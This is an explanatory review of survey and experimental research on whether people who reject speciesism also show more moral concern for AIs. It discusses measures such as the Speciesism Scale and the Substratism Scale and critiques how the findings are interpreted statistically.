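# Do people who reject speciesism care more about AI? The evidence from surveys and experiments

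## Two moral exclusions and how they might be connected

Speciesism means giving a being less moral weight because of its species. Substratism means giving an artificial intelligence (AI) less moral weight because it is made of silicon and wires rather than living tissue. Psychologists have studied attitudes to animals for decades. Since about 2021, a small group of them, many at the Sentience Institute, a research organisation in New York, have also studied which people extend moral concern to AIs, and why. They took many of their measures from the animal research, along with the guess that people who reject speciesism will also tend to reject substratism.

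Caviola, Everett and Faber (2018) recount in *The Moral Standing of Animals* that the word "speciesism" came into use in the 1970s as a deliberate parallel to "racism" and "sexism". "Substratism" is much newer. O'Toole (2026), in *Word*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, found "anti-substratism" in a December 2017 tweet advertising a talk called "Can machines feel?"

### The terms

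The standard example of speciesism is how people in Western countries treat pigs and dogs. The two animals have similar mental and emotional capabilities, yet people keep dogs as members of the family and eat pigs. Caviola and colleagues distinguish a descriptive sense of "speciesism", which refers only to something people do and can readily admit to, from a normative sense, which adds that they should not do it. Psychologists use the descriptive sense, and antispeciesism is then the rejection of species as a reason to give a being less moral weight.

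Suppose a customer feels guilty about being rude to a support agent, but stops feeling guilty when she learns that the agent was software. Whether this is substratism depends on why her guilt went away. If she thinks software cannot be hurt, she holds a factual belief, which may well be correct. If she would feel no guilt even if she accepted that she had hurt it, because she thinks hurt matters only in biological beings, that is substratism as defined in *Substratism* (Ladak, Pauketat and colleagues, 2026), which developed a scale to measure it. Similarly, someone who cares less about pigs only because he believes they feel less is relying on a factual belief. Much of the difficulty in this research comes from telling whether people care less about a being because of what they believe it can feel or because of the kind of being it is.

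Moral concern means treating a being's interests as mattering for that being's own sake. Someone who moves a snail off a footpath so nobody steps on it shows moral concern for the snail, but someone who avoids scratching a neighbour's bicycle shows it for the neighbour, not the bicycle. Many of the papers use "moral consideration" to mean the same thing. They call the beings who receive it moral patients, and the boundary around those beings the moral circle.

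Sentience is the capacity for good or bad experiences, such as pleasure and pain. A dog feels pain when someone steps on its paw, while a smoke alarm reacts to smoke but, as far as anyone can tell, feels nothing. Mind attribution (often called "mind perception" in the papers) is a person's judgement about what mental capacities something has, and it can be wrong. It has two parts: attributing agency, the capacity to plan and act, and attributing experience, the capacity to sense and feel. A driver who thinks that the satnav has worked out a way around a traffic jam attributes agency to it. A driver who feels bad about ignoring its directions, because it might mind, attributes experience. Summarising earlier work, *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) reports that people see moderate agency in AIs but little experience. This works against moral concern for AIs, because people mostly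 reserve such concern for beings that they think can feel.

Three statistics recur throughout this research. A correlation, r, shows how closely two measures rise and fall together across people, from −1 to 1. Among 242 American adults, Caviola and colleagues found that speciesism correlated with sexism at r = .41 and with empathic concern for other people at r = −.46. Squaring r gives the share of variation the two measures have in common, which is about 17% for an r of .41. A standardised coefficient, β, comes from a model with several predictors. If age had a β of −.30 on concern for AIs, a person one standard deviation older than another, but equal on every other predictor, would show .30 standard deviations less concern on average. Reliability, α, usually lies between 0 and 1 and shows how consistently the items of a scale measure one thing. In the same 242 people, α was .75 for a seven-item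 racism scale and .97 for a ten-item scale of attitudes to lesbians and gay men.

### Three questions that are easy to run together

Whether the two exclusions are unjustified is a question for moral philosophy, and the answers may differ for animals and AIs. Those who defend giving humans priority cite self-consciousness, moral agency and greater cognitive capacities. Critics reply that some animals have these capacities in rudimentary form, and that people give full priority to infants and to humans with severe cognitive disabilities, who do not fully have them. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, allow that some digital minds might be sentient or have other claims to moral status, but warn that current human norms will not always fit them. A philosopher could consistently reject speciesism and still hold that being made of biological material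 matters morally, or accept speciesism and deny that it does.

No survey can settle that. Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2022) say so about their own experiments in *Humans first*, but add that the findings can inform the debate indirectly, for instance if people's priorities turn out to rest on factors philosophers consider morally irrelevant. A post on the blog of Oxford's Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics likewise treats what to make of the psychology of speciesism as "a separate, moral question", but suggests that speciesism's link with racism might make some readers uneasy about it.

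The evidence is fairly clear that most people rank animals and AIs below humans. In *Humans first*, Caviola and colleagues ran six studies with 2,217 participants, who had to choose which of two individuals to help in an emergency. Most chose the human over the animal even when the researchers stipulated that the animal's mental capacities equalled or exceeded the human's. Other things equal, though, participants favoured the individual with greater mental capacity. *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025) reports six experiments in which participants treated robots differently from humans even though the robots were, by stipulation, perfectly human-like.

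These findings are averages, so they don't show whether the same people exclude both animals and AIs. In an invented example, four people rate their concern for animals at 40, 50, 60 and 70 out of 100, and their concern for AIs at 5, 10, 15 and 20, in some order. Whatever the order, the averages are 55 for animals and 12.5 for AIs, and everyone rates AIs far below animals.

| Concern for animals | Concern for AIs, same order | Concern for AIs, mixed order | Concern for AIs, reverse order |
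|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 50 | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| 60 | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| 70 | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| r with concern for animals | 1 | 0 | −1 |

So a society could exclude both animals and AIs almost unanimously even if a person's attitude to pigs didn't predict their attitude to chatbots. To test whether the two attitudes are correlated across people, researchers have to ask the same respondents about both. A survey by the Sentience Institute does this, with one index for moral consideration of nonhuman animals and another for moral concern for AIs.

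### The expectation of a parallel

Researchers had very little data when they began to write about substratism. Harris and Anthis (2021) reviewed 294 research and discussion items in *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities* and found little empirical work, mainly a few psychological studies of attitudes to robots and other artificial entities. In *Psychological Perspectives Relevant to Artificial Sentience*, a review published the same month, Pauketat (2021) described substratism as the devaluing of artificial entities for their material composition "in a psychological process similar to speciesism", and proposed that both are prejudices against nonhumans.

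Pauketat based her argument on social dominance orientation, a measured preference for some groups standing above others. Earlier studies had linked this preference to speciesism, and had linked both to moral exclusion. She inferred that substratism would probably have a similar effect on artificial entities, though she wrote only that "It seems likely" and said elsewhere in the review that little was known about substratism. Her inference is an analogy from evidence about humans and animals, and she reported no correlation between speciesism and substratism. For insight in the meantime, she suggested looking at the stigma attached to prosthetics and the feeling that cultured meat is unnatural, neither of which has much to do with hierarchy between groups. If unease about unnatural materials drives substratism, it may resemble speciesism only slightly.

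In *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences*, Pauketat and Anthis (2022) expected the social psychology of human-animal relations to extend to human-AI relations, and people high in social dominance orientation to show less concern for AIs. Earlier work gave them some support. Research going back to the 1990s had found that people apply to computers many of the social rules they apply to each other, and the robot ethicists Kate Darling and Mark Coeckelbergh had compared how humans treat animals with how they seem set to treat robots. Lucius Caviola later suggested in the essay *AI rights will divide us* that substratism could prove as persistent as speciesism, which people have made so little progress in overcoming. His forecast is about how long most people will hold an attitude, and it could come true even if the two attitudes were uncorrelated.

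### Four hypotheses

Pauketat's argument is a version of the hypothesis of generalised prejudice. People who score high on one prejudice tend to score high on others, and in earlier studies a single common factor accounted for 50 to 60% of the variation in different prejudices. If speciesism and substratism both belong to this family, they should correlate with each other and with racism, sexism and social dominance orientation. If a preference for hierarchy is their common cause, controlling for it should weaken the correlation between speciesism and substratism.

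Caviola and colleagues had already run a test of this kind for speciesism in 2018. Speciesism correlated with social dominance orientation at .42 and with racism at .32. Controlling for social dominance orientation reduced the correlation with racism to .01 and the one with homophobia from .17 to .04. This is close to what the hypothesis requires, but speciesism still correlated with sexism at .20 and with empathic concern at −.31. So even for attitudes to animals, social dominance orientation accounts for only some of these correlations, and in 2021 nobody had established the corresponding pattern for AIs.

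A correlation could also come from a shared moral principle. Some people hold that moral standing depends on sentience, and a person who applies this consistently has no reason to exclude a being because of its species or because it isn't biological. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2025) discusses both insects and AI systems in terms of sentience. If this principle explains the correlation, people who hold it should care about both animals and AIs, and that concern should be more closely associated with their belief about sentience than with their views on race or gender.

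However, this prediction depends on whether people believe the AI is sentient. Someone can hold the principle firmly and also believe that no computer can feel anything. That person rejects speciesism and gives AIs no moral concern, but is not a substratist, because their moral judgement does not depend on what a being is made of. The hypothesis therefore predicts a clear link when respondents accept that the AI in question is sentient, and perhaps none when they are asked about a present-day chatbot.

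Shared mind attribution could also explain the link, without people applying any moral principle. Some people may simply see minds more readily than others, in both crabs and chatbots. Since people who see more mind in a being usually show more concern for it, concern for animals and concern for AI would then be correlated. Researchers can test this by holding perceived mind constant, either statistically, by adding mind attribution to the model, or by design, by telling participants that the animal and the AI feel exactly as much as a human does. If mind attribution is the whole explanation, the link should disappear.

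People may attribute less mind to animals and machines because they already exclude them from moral concern. Research reviewed by Caviola and colleagues found that people who have recently eaten meat, or expect to eat it soon, credit animals with less mind. They seem to fit their judgement to what is convenient. Something similar may happen with machines. In *Anti Robot Speciesism*, participants saw perfectly human-like robots as lacking consciousness and a soul because the robots were not biological. If people deny robots a mind because of what they are made of, then controlling for perceived mind also removes part of the bias the analysis was meant to isolate. If the link between the two exclusions disappeared under that control, shared mind attribution could explain it, but the result would not rule out a deeper common bias that leads people to deny minds to both.

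Finally, the two exclusions may have separate causes. Most people eat animals, so they have a daily stake in how they regard them. Attitudes to AIs may depend on things that have no obvious counterpart for pigs. Pauketat and Anthis included several of these among their candidate predictors: being a science fiction fan, believing that technological objects can have a spirit, and feeling that machines threaten human jobs or human distinctiveness. If the causes are separate, speciesism and substratism should correlate only weakly, and strong predictors of one should be poor predictors of the other.

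The four explanations can all be partly true at once, and a correlation alone does little to distinguish them. Generalised prejudice, a shared principle and shared mind attribution can all produce a positive r. To tell them apart, researchers have to measure dominance, moral principles and perceived minds well in the same people.

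## How attitudes to animals and perceived minds came to be measured, 2007–2019

Most of the measures that researchers later applied to AIs were designed for other purposes. Between 2007 and 2019, psychologists developed some to find out which things people think have minds, and others to find out which beings people care about. The things people rated included a robot from early on, but for years robots were not researchers' main interest.

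### Two dimensions of mind

In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) investigated whether people judge minds on a single scale from less to more, or on several dimensions. In each survey, visitors to a website compared 13 characters in pairs, 78 pairs in all, on one question, such as which of the two was more capable of feeling pain. The characters included a five-year-old girl, a man in a persistent vegetative state, a frog, a family dog, God and Kismet, a "sociable" robot that responds to people with its gaze, facial expressions, posture and babbling. Eighteen versions of the survey covered mental capacities and six covered personal judgements, such as which character it would be more painful to harm. The researchers analysed 2,399 completed surveys from 2,040 people.

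They averaged the ratings for each character and found two groups of capacities that rose and fell together from one character to the next. Experience covered 11 capacities, led by hunger, fear and pain, and accounted for 88% of the variance. Agency covered seven, including self-control, memory and planning, and accounted for 8%. Characters with more of one mostly had more of the other, so the case for a second dimension depends on exceptions such as God, to whom respondents gave a lot of agency and little experience. Respondents rated Kismet very low on experience and somewhat higher on agency, but far below the adult humans on both.

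Reluctance to harm a character correlated more strongly with its perceived experience (.85) than with its perceived agency (.26), while judgements that it deserved punishment correlated more strongly with agency (.82) than with experience (.22). These correlations are the main evidence for the idea that people extend moral concern to whatever they think can feel. In the Harvard Gazette's article on the study, *What does it mean to have a mind?* (2007), Kurt Gray listed whether robots can ever have moral worth among the questions that depend on these perceptions.

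However, Gray and colleagues calculated those correlations across 13 characters, not across people. They show that the characters people credit with more feeling are the ones people would least like to harm. Research on individual differences needs evidence that someone who sees more feeling in Kismet than her neighbour does would also be more reluctant to harm it, which these correlations don't provide. The *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception* does compare groups of respondents. Republicans, for example, saw less agency in the robot than Democrats did, but this was one of 234 comparisons. Of those, 23 reached statistical significance, when chance alone would produce about 12.

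Psychologists still argue about the number of dimensions. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, think it is premature to conclude that people divide mental life itself into experience and agency. For AIs, what the experience factor includes matters at least as much as the number of dimensions. Of its 11 items, hunger has the strongest loading and joy the weakest. Someone could be certain that a machine never gets hungry and still wonder whether it could be happy, and a single experience score would hide this difference.

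### People who see minds everywhere

Anthropomorphism means attributing human characteristics to things that are not human. Waytz, Epley and Cacioppo (2010), in *Social Cognition Unbound*, give the examples of wrathful gods, fickle computers and selfish genes. They suspected that some people anthropomorphize much more than others, and built the Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire to measure these differences.

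The Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire has 15 scored items about animals, natural things and technology. Respondents rate from 0 to 10 the extent to which, for example, a fish has free will, the ocean has consciousness or a computer has a mind of its own. Other items cover qualities that don't require a mind, such as durability, so that researchers can separate anthropomorphism from a habit of giving high ratings to everything. In Waytz, Cacioppo and Epley (2010), *Who Sees Human?*, scores predicted how much moral care and concern people gave an agent, and how much they trusted it and held it responsible. So people who saw more mind in nonhumans also tended to show more moral concern, which has to be true if a shared tendency to attribute minds is to explain why the same person cares about crabs and chatbots.

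Expert reviewers for *Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire (IDAQ)* (2025), an entry in the HRI Scale Database of scales for human-robot interaction research, confirm that the questionnaire's developers tested its factor structure, reliability and validity, but note that ten of the 40 initial items were never published. The wording of the questions is a more serious concern. *The 6-item specific object anthropomorphism scale*, which presents a simpler alternative, suggests that adults may score low because the wording is abstract and philosophical, and because many of them read the items as irrational claims rather than metaphors. People who treat machines as if they had minds in daily life may therefore still answer 0 when asked whether technology has intentions.

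The total score also makes it hard to compare animals with AIs, because it adds up answers about both. If the total predicts concern for AIs, the technology items may account for the whole relationship, in which case the result would not show whether people who see minds in fish also see them in software. Researchers can avoid this by scoring the three kinds of item separately.

### Denying minds to animals that people eat

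Both instruments rest on the assumption that moral concern follows from judgements about minds. Research on meat eating suggests that the order can be reversed. Most people don't want to hurt animals, yet most eat them, which psychologists call the meat paradox. In *Don't Mind Meat?*, Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues (2012) proposed that people relieve the discomfort this causes by denying that the animals they eat have much of a mind.

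The researchers ran three studies. In the first, participants attributed less mind to the animals they considered suitable to eat. That could be because people choose to eat animals that have less of a mind, so in the second study the researchers reminded meat eaters of the connection between meat and animal suffering. The meat eaters then attributed less mind to food animals. In the third, participants denied more mind when they expected to eat meat shortly afterwards, and those who did so felt less bad about it. The animal was the same in each condition, so the difference came from participants' reasons for thinking about it in a certain way.

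The finding complicates every analysis that "controls for" perceived minds. Caviola and colleagues tried to avoid this problem in one of their studies by presenting the questions about animals' intelligence and suffering as a biology quiz and asking participants to be as accurate as possible. They concede that people's intuitive perceptions outside the quiz may be more biased and may still affect how they treat animals.

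### Circles of moral concern

Judging that a pig can suffer is different from caring about it. Crimston, Bain and colleagues (2016) measured caring directly with the Moral Expansiveness Scale. Respondents place each of 30 entities, including family members, foreigners, murderers, chimpanzees, bees, trees and coral reefs, in one of four zones: the inner circle of moral concern (3 points), the outer circle (2), the fringes of moral concern (1) or outside the moral boundary (0). Total scores range from 0 to 90.

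The scale is useful because people don't have to choose between humans and animals; someone can put both her sister and a cow in the inner circle. But the total score doesn't show which entities she put there. Eighteen of the entities are human and 12 are not. A respondent who put all 18 humans in the inner circle and everything else outside would score 54. So would one who put the 12 nonhumans in the inner circle and all the humans on the fringes. Real respondents are less extreme, but anyone who wants to know whether moral concern for animals goes with moral concern for AIs has to look at the ratings of individual entities, and none of the original 30 was a machine.

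### The Speciesism Scale

Scales of attitudes to animals already existed in 2018, but Caviola and colleagues thought they mixed moral views with factual ones. For example, one item called most cosmetics research on animals "unnecessary and invalid", and someone who thinks such research is valid but cruel has no good way to answer it. Caviola and colleagues wanted a scale that isolated speciesism in the descriptive sense.

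They began with 27 items, after taking advice from the philosophers Peter Singer and Oscar Horta and the legal scholar Steven Wise. In the first of their five studies, 1,108 Americans rated the items from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Items about the wrongness of eating fish, eggs and meat formed a separate group, which correlated with the speciesism items at only −.35. So plenty of people disapprove of treating animals badly in general but make an exception for dinner. The researchers dropped that group, and gave low priority to items that depended on factual beliefs, such as one about whether pigs can suffer as much as dogs. Six items survived (the first in its original wording, the others paraphrased):

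- "Morally, animals always count for less than humans."
- People are entitled to use animals in any way they like.
- Keeping circus animals to entertain people is acceptable.
- There is nothing wrong with buying and selling animals as if they were property.
- The law should give chimpanzees some basic protections, for instance against being killed or tortured (reverse-scored).
- Medical experiments that would be out of the question on any human are acceptable on animals.

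A person's score is the average of their six answers, with the chimpanzee item reverse-scored. The mean was 3.64, a little below the midpoint of 4, and reliability was .81. In the second study, 333 people completed the scale again after four weeks, and their two scores correlated at .88, so the scale measures something more stable than a passing mood.

The third study, with 242 Americans, measured how speciesism correlated with other attitudes. The last column of the table below shows each correlation after controlling for social dominance orientation. System justification is a tendency to defend the existing social order, and right-wing authoritarianism combines deference to authority with hostility to people who defy convention.

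| Measure | r with speciesism | r controlling for social dominance orientation |
|---|---|---|
| Empathic concern | −.46 | −.31 |
| Social dominance orientation | .42 | – |
| Sexism | .41 | .20 |
| Racism | .32 | .01 |
| System justification | .25 | .15 |
| Political conservatism | .25 | .07 |
| Homophobia | .17 | .04 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | −.17 | .05 |
| Right-wing authoritarianism | .14 | −.08 |

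*A New, Validated Measure Of Speciesism*, a summary for animal advocates by the research organisation Faunalytics, describes the correlations with sexism, racism and homophobia as significant and sizeable. That is fair for sexism and racism. Because they ran nine tests, Caviola and colleagues required a p-value below .006. They counted the correlation with homophobia (.17) as passing and the equally strong one with open-minded thinking (−.17) as failing. In a sample of 242, an r of .17 gives a p-value of about .008, so neither passes. The strongest correlation in the table is with a lack of empathic concern for other people.

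The last two studies tested whether scores predict what people do. In the fourth, 140 Americans divided 100 points between pairs of charities, knowing that the researchers would donate $100 according to everyone's choices. On average, they gave 68 points to a charity for humans and 32 to one for animals. Between charities for dogs and pigs, they gave 69 to the one for dogs and 31 to the one for pigs. They also gave 72 to a charity for humans with severe mental disabilities and 28 to one for chimpanzees, even though they rated the chimpanzees as more intelligent (67 versus 54 on a 100-point scale) and about equally able to suffer.

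Participants who scored higher on speciesism favoured the higher-status group more strongly in all three pairs. The standardised coefficients were .46 for humans over animals, .30 for disabled humans over chimpanzees and .27 for dogs over pigs, after controlling for social dominance orientation, empathic concern and beliefs about each group's intelligence and capacity to suffer. However, participants with higher speciesism scores also thought animals less intelligent (r = −.27) and less able to suffer (r = −.29), which could reflect either motivated denial of animals' minds or an honest difference of opinion about animals.

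The donation study cost participants nothing, so in the fifth study participants gave their time instead. Each of 99 students at a British university chose to give written feedback either to a group seeking legal rights for chimpanzees or to a charity for homeless people. The 33 who chose the chimpanzee group averaged 2.73 on the Speciesism Scale, and the other 66 averaged 3.31. After controls, each extra point on the scale multiplied the odds of choosing the homeless charity by 3.43, according to the regression table. (The paper's text reports an increase of 195%, which would be a factor of 2.95.) Students who picked a meat snack at the end also scored higher on the scale than those who picked a vegetarian one (3.47 against 2.98), but this result fell just short of significance after controls.

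### A preference for hierarchy

The shrunken correlations fit the Social Dominance Human-Animal Relations Model, which Dhont, Hodson and Leite had proposed in 2016. In this model, social dominance orientation produces prejudice against immigrants and minorities when people apply it to ethnic groups, and speciesism when they apply it to species.

In several studies, Dhont and colleagues found the pattern the model predicts. Jaeger (2024) recounts in *Prejudice Across Species Lines* that speciesist attitudes, ethnic prejudice and social dominance orientation were all positively correlated, and that the link between speciesism and ethnic prejudice was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for social dominance orientation. A later study by Jackson found the same three correlations, but speciesism and prejudice were still linked after this control.

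Most of these participants were students or online workers in English-speaking countries, so Jaeger turned to the European Values Survey, with 56,759 people in 46 countries. Those who would not want a neighbour of another race had 1.28 times the odds of agreeing more strongly that humans were meant to rule over nature, and 1.22 times after controls for age, education, religion, politics and similar factors. The effect is small, and a single item about ruling nature is a rough measure of speciesism. Dislike of groups that are not usually marginalised, such as large families, Christians and heavy drinkers, had no significant association with the item, though it should have had one if speciesists simply disliked everybody. Jaeger did not include social dominance orientation in either of his two studies, so his results add to the evidence for the overlap but do not test the explanation.

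In the time-giving study, however, the students who helped the chimpanzee group scored higher on social dominance orientation than those who helped the homeless (2.72 against 2.14), and lower on empathic concern. Caviola and colleagues advise against reading much into this, because the students' dominance scores were heavily skewed and an online pilot with 51 people showed no such difference. Still, the result suggests that when animals compete with disadvantaged humans for help, a dislike of hierarchy may lead people to favour the humans.

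A related theory, the Interspecies Model of Prejudice, starts from the divide people see between humans and animals. Calling people rats or apes degrades them only if those animals are already seen as having little worth. In support, another 2012 paper by Bastian and colleagues found that pointing out how similar animals are to humans increased concern for both animals and marginalised groups of people. Unlike most of the evidence for the hierarchy account, this was an experiment. It shows that the perceived divide can affect both attitudes, but it doesn't rule out a preference for hierarchy as a further cause.

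### Does the Speciesism Scale measure speciesism?

The scale has become the most widely used measure in the field. Schenk, Agranov and colleagues criticised it in *Rethinking the Measurement of Speciesism* (2026), published in the journal *Psychology of Human-Animal Intergroup Relations*. They objected that psychologists use the word "speciesism" for low moral concern for animals, approval of exploiting them and belief in human supremacy, though people can hold one of these attitudes without the others. They suggested a broader measure that would cover all three and include more species.

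In August, Jared Piazza argued for a narrower measure of speciesism in a comment also called *Rethinking the Measurement of Speciesism*. Singer defines speciesism as giving less weight to a being's interests because of its species when those interests are equal, for instance when a horse and a person would feel the same amount of pain. Piazza counted five of the six items as measuring approval of exploiting animals instead. The remaining item, the first, comes close to a judgement about equality, but only if readers take "always" to include cases where the interests are the same. He also cites a Spanish study in which the scale correlated so highly with a general measure of attitudes to using animals that the two were hard to tell apart.

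A respondent can be a thoroughgoing speciesist by Singer's definition and still score as an antispeciesist on this scale. One hypothetical respondent is certain that a human's pain matters more than an equal pain in any animal, so she answers 7 to the first item. She also finds cruelty repulsive, so she answers 1 to the items on circuses, trading animals, medical experiments and using animals however we like, and she strongly supports legal rights for chimpanzees. Her average is 2.0, far below the mean of 3.64.

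Caviola and his co-authors do not seem to have replied so far, but their donation study provides part of an answer. Both charities in each pair promised that $10 would spare one individual a day of pain and suffering, which makes the interests at stake about as equal as a charity appeal can. Speciesism scores still predicted who favoured the humans. Contributors to the British Psychological Society's magazine The Psychologist had earlier complained that the scale only compares animals with humans. Its items do, but scores in the same study also predicted who favoured dogs over pigs. The scale therefore seems to measure some of what Singer meant by speciesism, mixed with an unknown amount of plain approval of using animals.

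That mixture affects how to interpret the scale's correlations with other measures. If scores predict meat eating, the finding is partly circular, since people who approve of using animals are more likely to eat them. If scores predict indifference to AIs, the reason might be a shared disregard for beings outside one's own kind, or a general easygoingness about using things. The second explanation is more plausible when the measure of attitudes to AIs copies the wording of the animal items, as a later adaptation of the scale did. A weak correlation would also be ambiguous, because respondents like the woman above would score at the wrong end of the scale.

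Better items are hard to write. Piazza suggests asking respondents whether it is more wrong for fishing companies to kill whales than sharks. But someone might agree because she believes that whales suffer more, which is consistent with Singer's principle. To meet Piazza's own standard, an item would have to say that the two animals suffer equally, and respondents would have to believe it.

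## The first survey of what predicts concern for AIs, 2021–2022

The first measure of substratism was a lightly edited Speciesism Scale. In *Extending Perspective Taking to Non-Human Animals and Artificial Entities*, Ladak, Wilks and Anthis (2023) tested whether imagining the point of view of a pig or an AI makes people more concerned for it. In the pig experiment, they used the Speciesism Scale to measure attitudes to animals in general. For the AI experiment, they made a Substratism Scale by changing the target from "animals" to "artificial beings" and keeping the format of six items rated from 1 to 7.

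The AI in the second experiment was a digital human, an imagined computer copy of a human mind that the paper calls an "emulation". It works in a factory until it becomes obsolete and someone shuts it down. The two experiments had different participants.

| | Speciesism Scale | Substratism Scale |
|---|---|---|
| First item | "Morally, animals always count for less than humans" | "Morally, artificial beings always count for less than humans" |
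| Participants | 271 | 273 |
| Reliability (α) | .86 | .92 |
| Mean score without special instructions | 3.27 | 4.14 |
| r with moral concern for the group | −.62 (farmed pigs) | −.67 (digital humans) |
| r with empathy for the individual in the story | −.31 | −.46 |
| r with feeling close to that individual | −.35 | −.49 |

People with higher scores on either scale showed less concern for the group and less empathy for the individual they had read about. Answers to the six items of the Substratism Scale also correlate more strongly with each other than answers to the other scale's items do. This may be because the six items measure one attitude well, or because people who have rarely thought about the treatment of artificial beings answer all of them from a single general impression.

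### What the change of target does to an item

The second item in Caviola, Everett and Faber's *Speciesism Scale* is "Humans have the right to use animals however they want to." Most readers accept that animals can suffer, so agreeing with this is a moral judgement. Someone who agrees with the same sentence about artificial beings may only believe that those beings feel nothing, which isn't substratism. The item on trading animals like possessions has the same problem when applied to machines, because people buy robot vacuum cleaners without thinking that the machines could mind.

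The item on legal rights for chimpanzees is also hard to adapt to AIs, for a different reason: it names one of the most intelligent animals, which has no agreed equivalent among AIs. Ladak and colleagues quote only the first of their six items, but say that all six closely follow the original wording. They list the measure as a limitation of their study and call for more work on it. *Substratism* later reported such work, in five studies with 2,129 participants.

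Their AI experiment also came close to testing directly whether the same people care about animals and AIs. Participants rated their moral concern for both farmed pigs and digital humans, but the paper doesn't give the correlation between the two ratings. The researchers averaged the pig rating with the ratings for dogs, family, other people, trees and rocks to measure general concern.

### Nine outcomes and six stages

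Pauketat and Anthis used the Substratism Scale in their own survey before Ladak and colleagues published the scale. They registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, and recruited 300 US adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Seventeen failed an attention check, which left 283. The survey defined artificial beings as intelligent entities built by humans, including robots, virtual copies of human brains and problem-solving programs, with or without a body, existing now or in the future. Participants could therefore have had anything from a chess program to a digital human in mind.

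The survey measured concern for AIs in nine ways. Participants judged how much mind AIs had in 2021 and how much future AIs will have, and whether the feelings of each are worth the same as human feelings. They also completed a 12-item version of the Moral Expansiveness Scale that included "robots" and "AI". They reported whether they thought fairness applies to artificial beings, how willing they were to campaign for AI rights, and how much they supported policies such as a ban on cruel treatment of autonomous AIs. They could also keep a $2 bonus or donate some of it to an organisation working to reduce the suffering of nonhumans.

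Participants attributed more mind to future AIs than to current ones, rating them 55 and 36 respectively on a scale from 0 to 100. The difference came from emotional capacities, since participants expected future AIs to think roughly as well as current ones but to feel more. They also rated the worth of AIs' feelings, compared with humans', higher for future AIs (3.15 on a scale from 1 to 7) than for current ones (1.92). At least some of the low concern for current AIs therefore seems to reflect a belief about what those systems can feel.

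Pauketat and Anthis then added the predictors to the model in six stages, starting with broad traits and ending with feelings about AIs, and calculated how much more of the variation it explained at each stage. The table shows the results for excluding AIs from fairness, the outcome the predictors explained best.

| Stage | Predictors added | Variance explained so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Age, gender, race, income, education, diet, religion, politics, contact with AIs | 13% |
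| 2 | Planning for the future, thinking abstractly | 13% |
| 3 | Social dominance orientation, science fiction fan identity | 24% |
| 4 | Human-centric norms, anthropomorphism, global citizenship, openness to experience, techno-animism | 45% |
| 5 | Affinity for technology, substratism, perceived human-AI overlap, threat to jobs and safety, threat to human identity | 64% |
| 6 | Positive emotions, negative emotions | 70% |

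Techno-animism is the belief that technological objects can have a spirit or life force. One survey item measuring it is "The boundaries between humanity, nature, and technology are vague and interchangeable." Human-centric norms are what participants think the people important to them do and believe.

### What went with excluding AIs

The table below shows the standardised coefficients for three of the nine outcomes. A positive coefficient means less concern in the first column and more concern in the other two. An asterisk marks results that stayed significant after correction for multiple tests.

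| Predictor | Excluding AIs from fairness | Mind attributed to future AIs | Moral expansiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substratism | .48* | −.30* | −.18 |
| Techno-animism | −.38* | .28* | .02 |
| Science fiction fan identity | −.36* | .30* | .07 |
| Positive emotions | −.29* | .19* | .08 |
| Human-centric norms | .15* | −.03 | −.09 |
| Anthropomorphism | −.07 | .08 | .07 |
| Diet with restrictions | −.04 | .08 | .07 |
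| Social dominance orientation | .02 | −.10 | −.02 |

A participant whose interest in science fiction was one standard deviation higher scored about 0.6 points lower on the seven-point exclusion scale, where the average score was 5.

The coefficients are not directly comparable, because each comes from the stage at which its predictor entered the model and controls only for predictors entered at that stage or earlier. The −.36 for science fiction fans does not control for techno-animism, substratism or emotions. If fans exclude AIs less because they feel warmly about them, that coefficient would shrink once emotions were added to the model. The −.29 for positive emotions controls for all the other predictors.

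Social dominance orientation had a coefficient of only .02, even though it entered the regression two stages before substratism, so substratism can't have absorbed its effect. Participants' politics, entered at the first stage, may have absorbed some of it, but even the coefficient for conservatism (.17) was not significant after correction. The result contradicts Pauketat and Anthis's prediction and counts against the idea that substratism is one of the generalised prejudices.

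The weak result for anthropomorphism is harder to interpret. If a general readiness to see minds explained concern for AIs, anthropomorphism should have been a strong predictor, but it predicted only the mind that participants attributed to current AIs and the worth they gave those AIs' feelings. Pauketat and Anthis measured it with eight items from the Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire, which combines answers about cheetahs with answers about robots. They also entered techno-animism at the same stage, and because the two measures overlap, this may have left little for anthropomorphism to explain.

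### Two questions that nearly coincide

Substratism had the strongest coefficient, but it was also the predictor most similar to the outcome. One substratism item is that artificial beings always count for less than humans. The exclusion measure includes the reverse-scored item "I believe that considerations of fairness apply to artificial beings too". Because the two measures cover such similar opinions, the coefficient is weak evidence that substratism explains exclusion.

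The two measures differ, since a person can believe that AIs count for less than humans and still think they deserve some fairness. A coefficient of .48 is consistent with many people holding both views. It is reasonable evidence that the Substratism Scale measures roughly what its name suggests, but poor evidence about why some people exclude AIs, which Pauketat and Anthis set out to learn.

Other predictors have the same problem to a lesser degree. The index of positive emotions includes compassion, and feeling compassion for AIs already involves some moral concern for them. One item in the norms measure is about whether AIs can have feelings, which is also one of the questions about mind. Pauketat and Anthis removed an even clearer overlap when they dropped an item on sharing humanity's resources with AIs from their measure of threat, though they did so because it reduced the measure's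 reliability.

It is hard to say exactly how much this inflated the 70%. The first four stages, without substratism or emotions, already explained 45%. But the model did much worse on outcomes that were less about AIs, explaining 19% of the variation in donations and 17% in moral expansiveness. With about 280 people, 30 random predictors would explain around 11% on average, so 17% is only a small improvement on chance. The standard adjustment for the number of predictors lowers the 70% for exclusion to 66% and the 17% for moral expansiveness to 7%.

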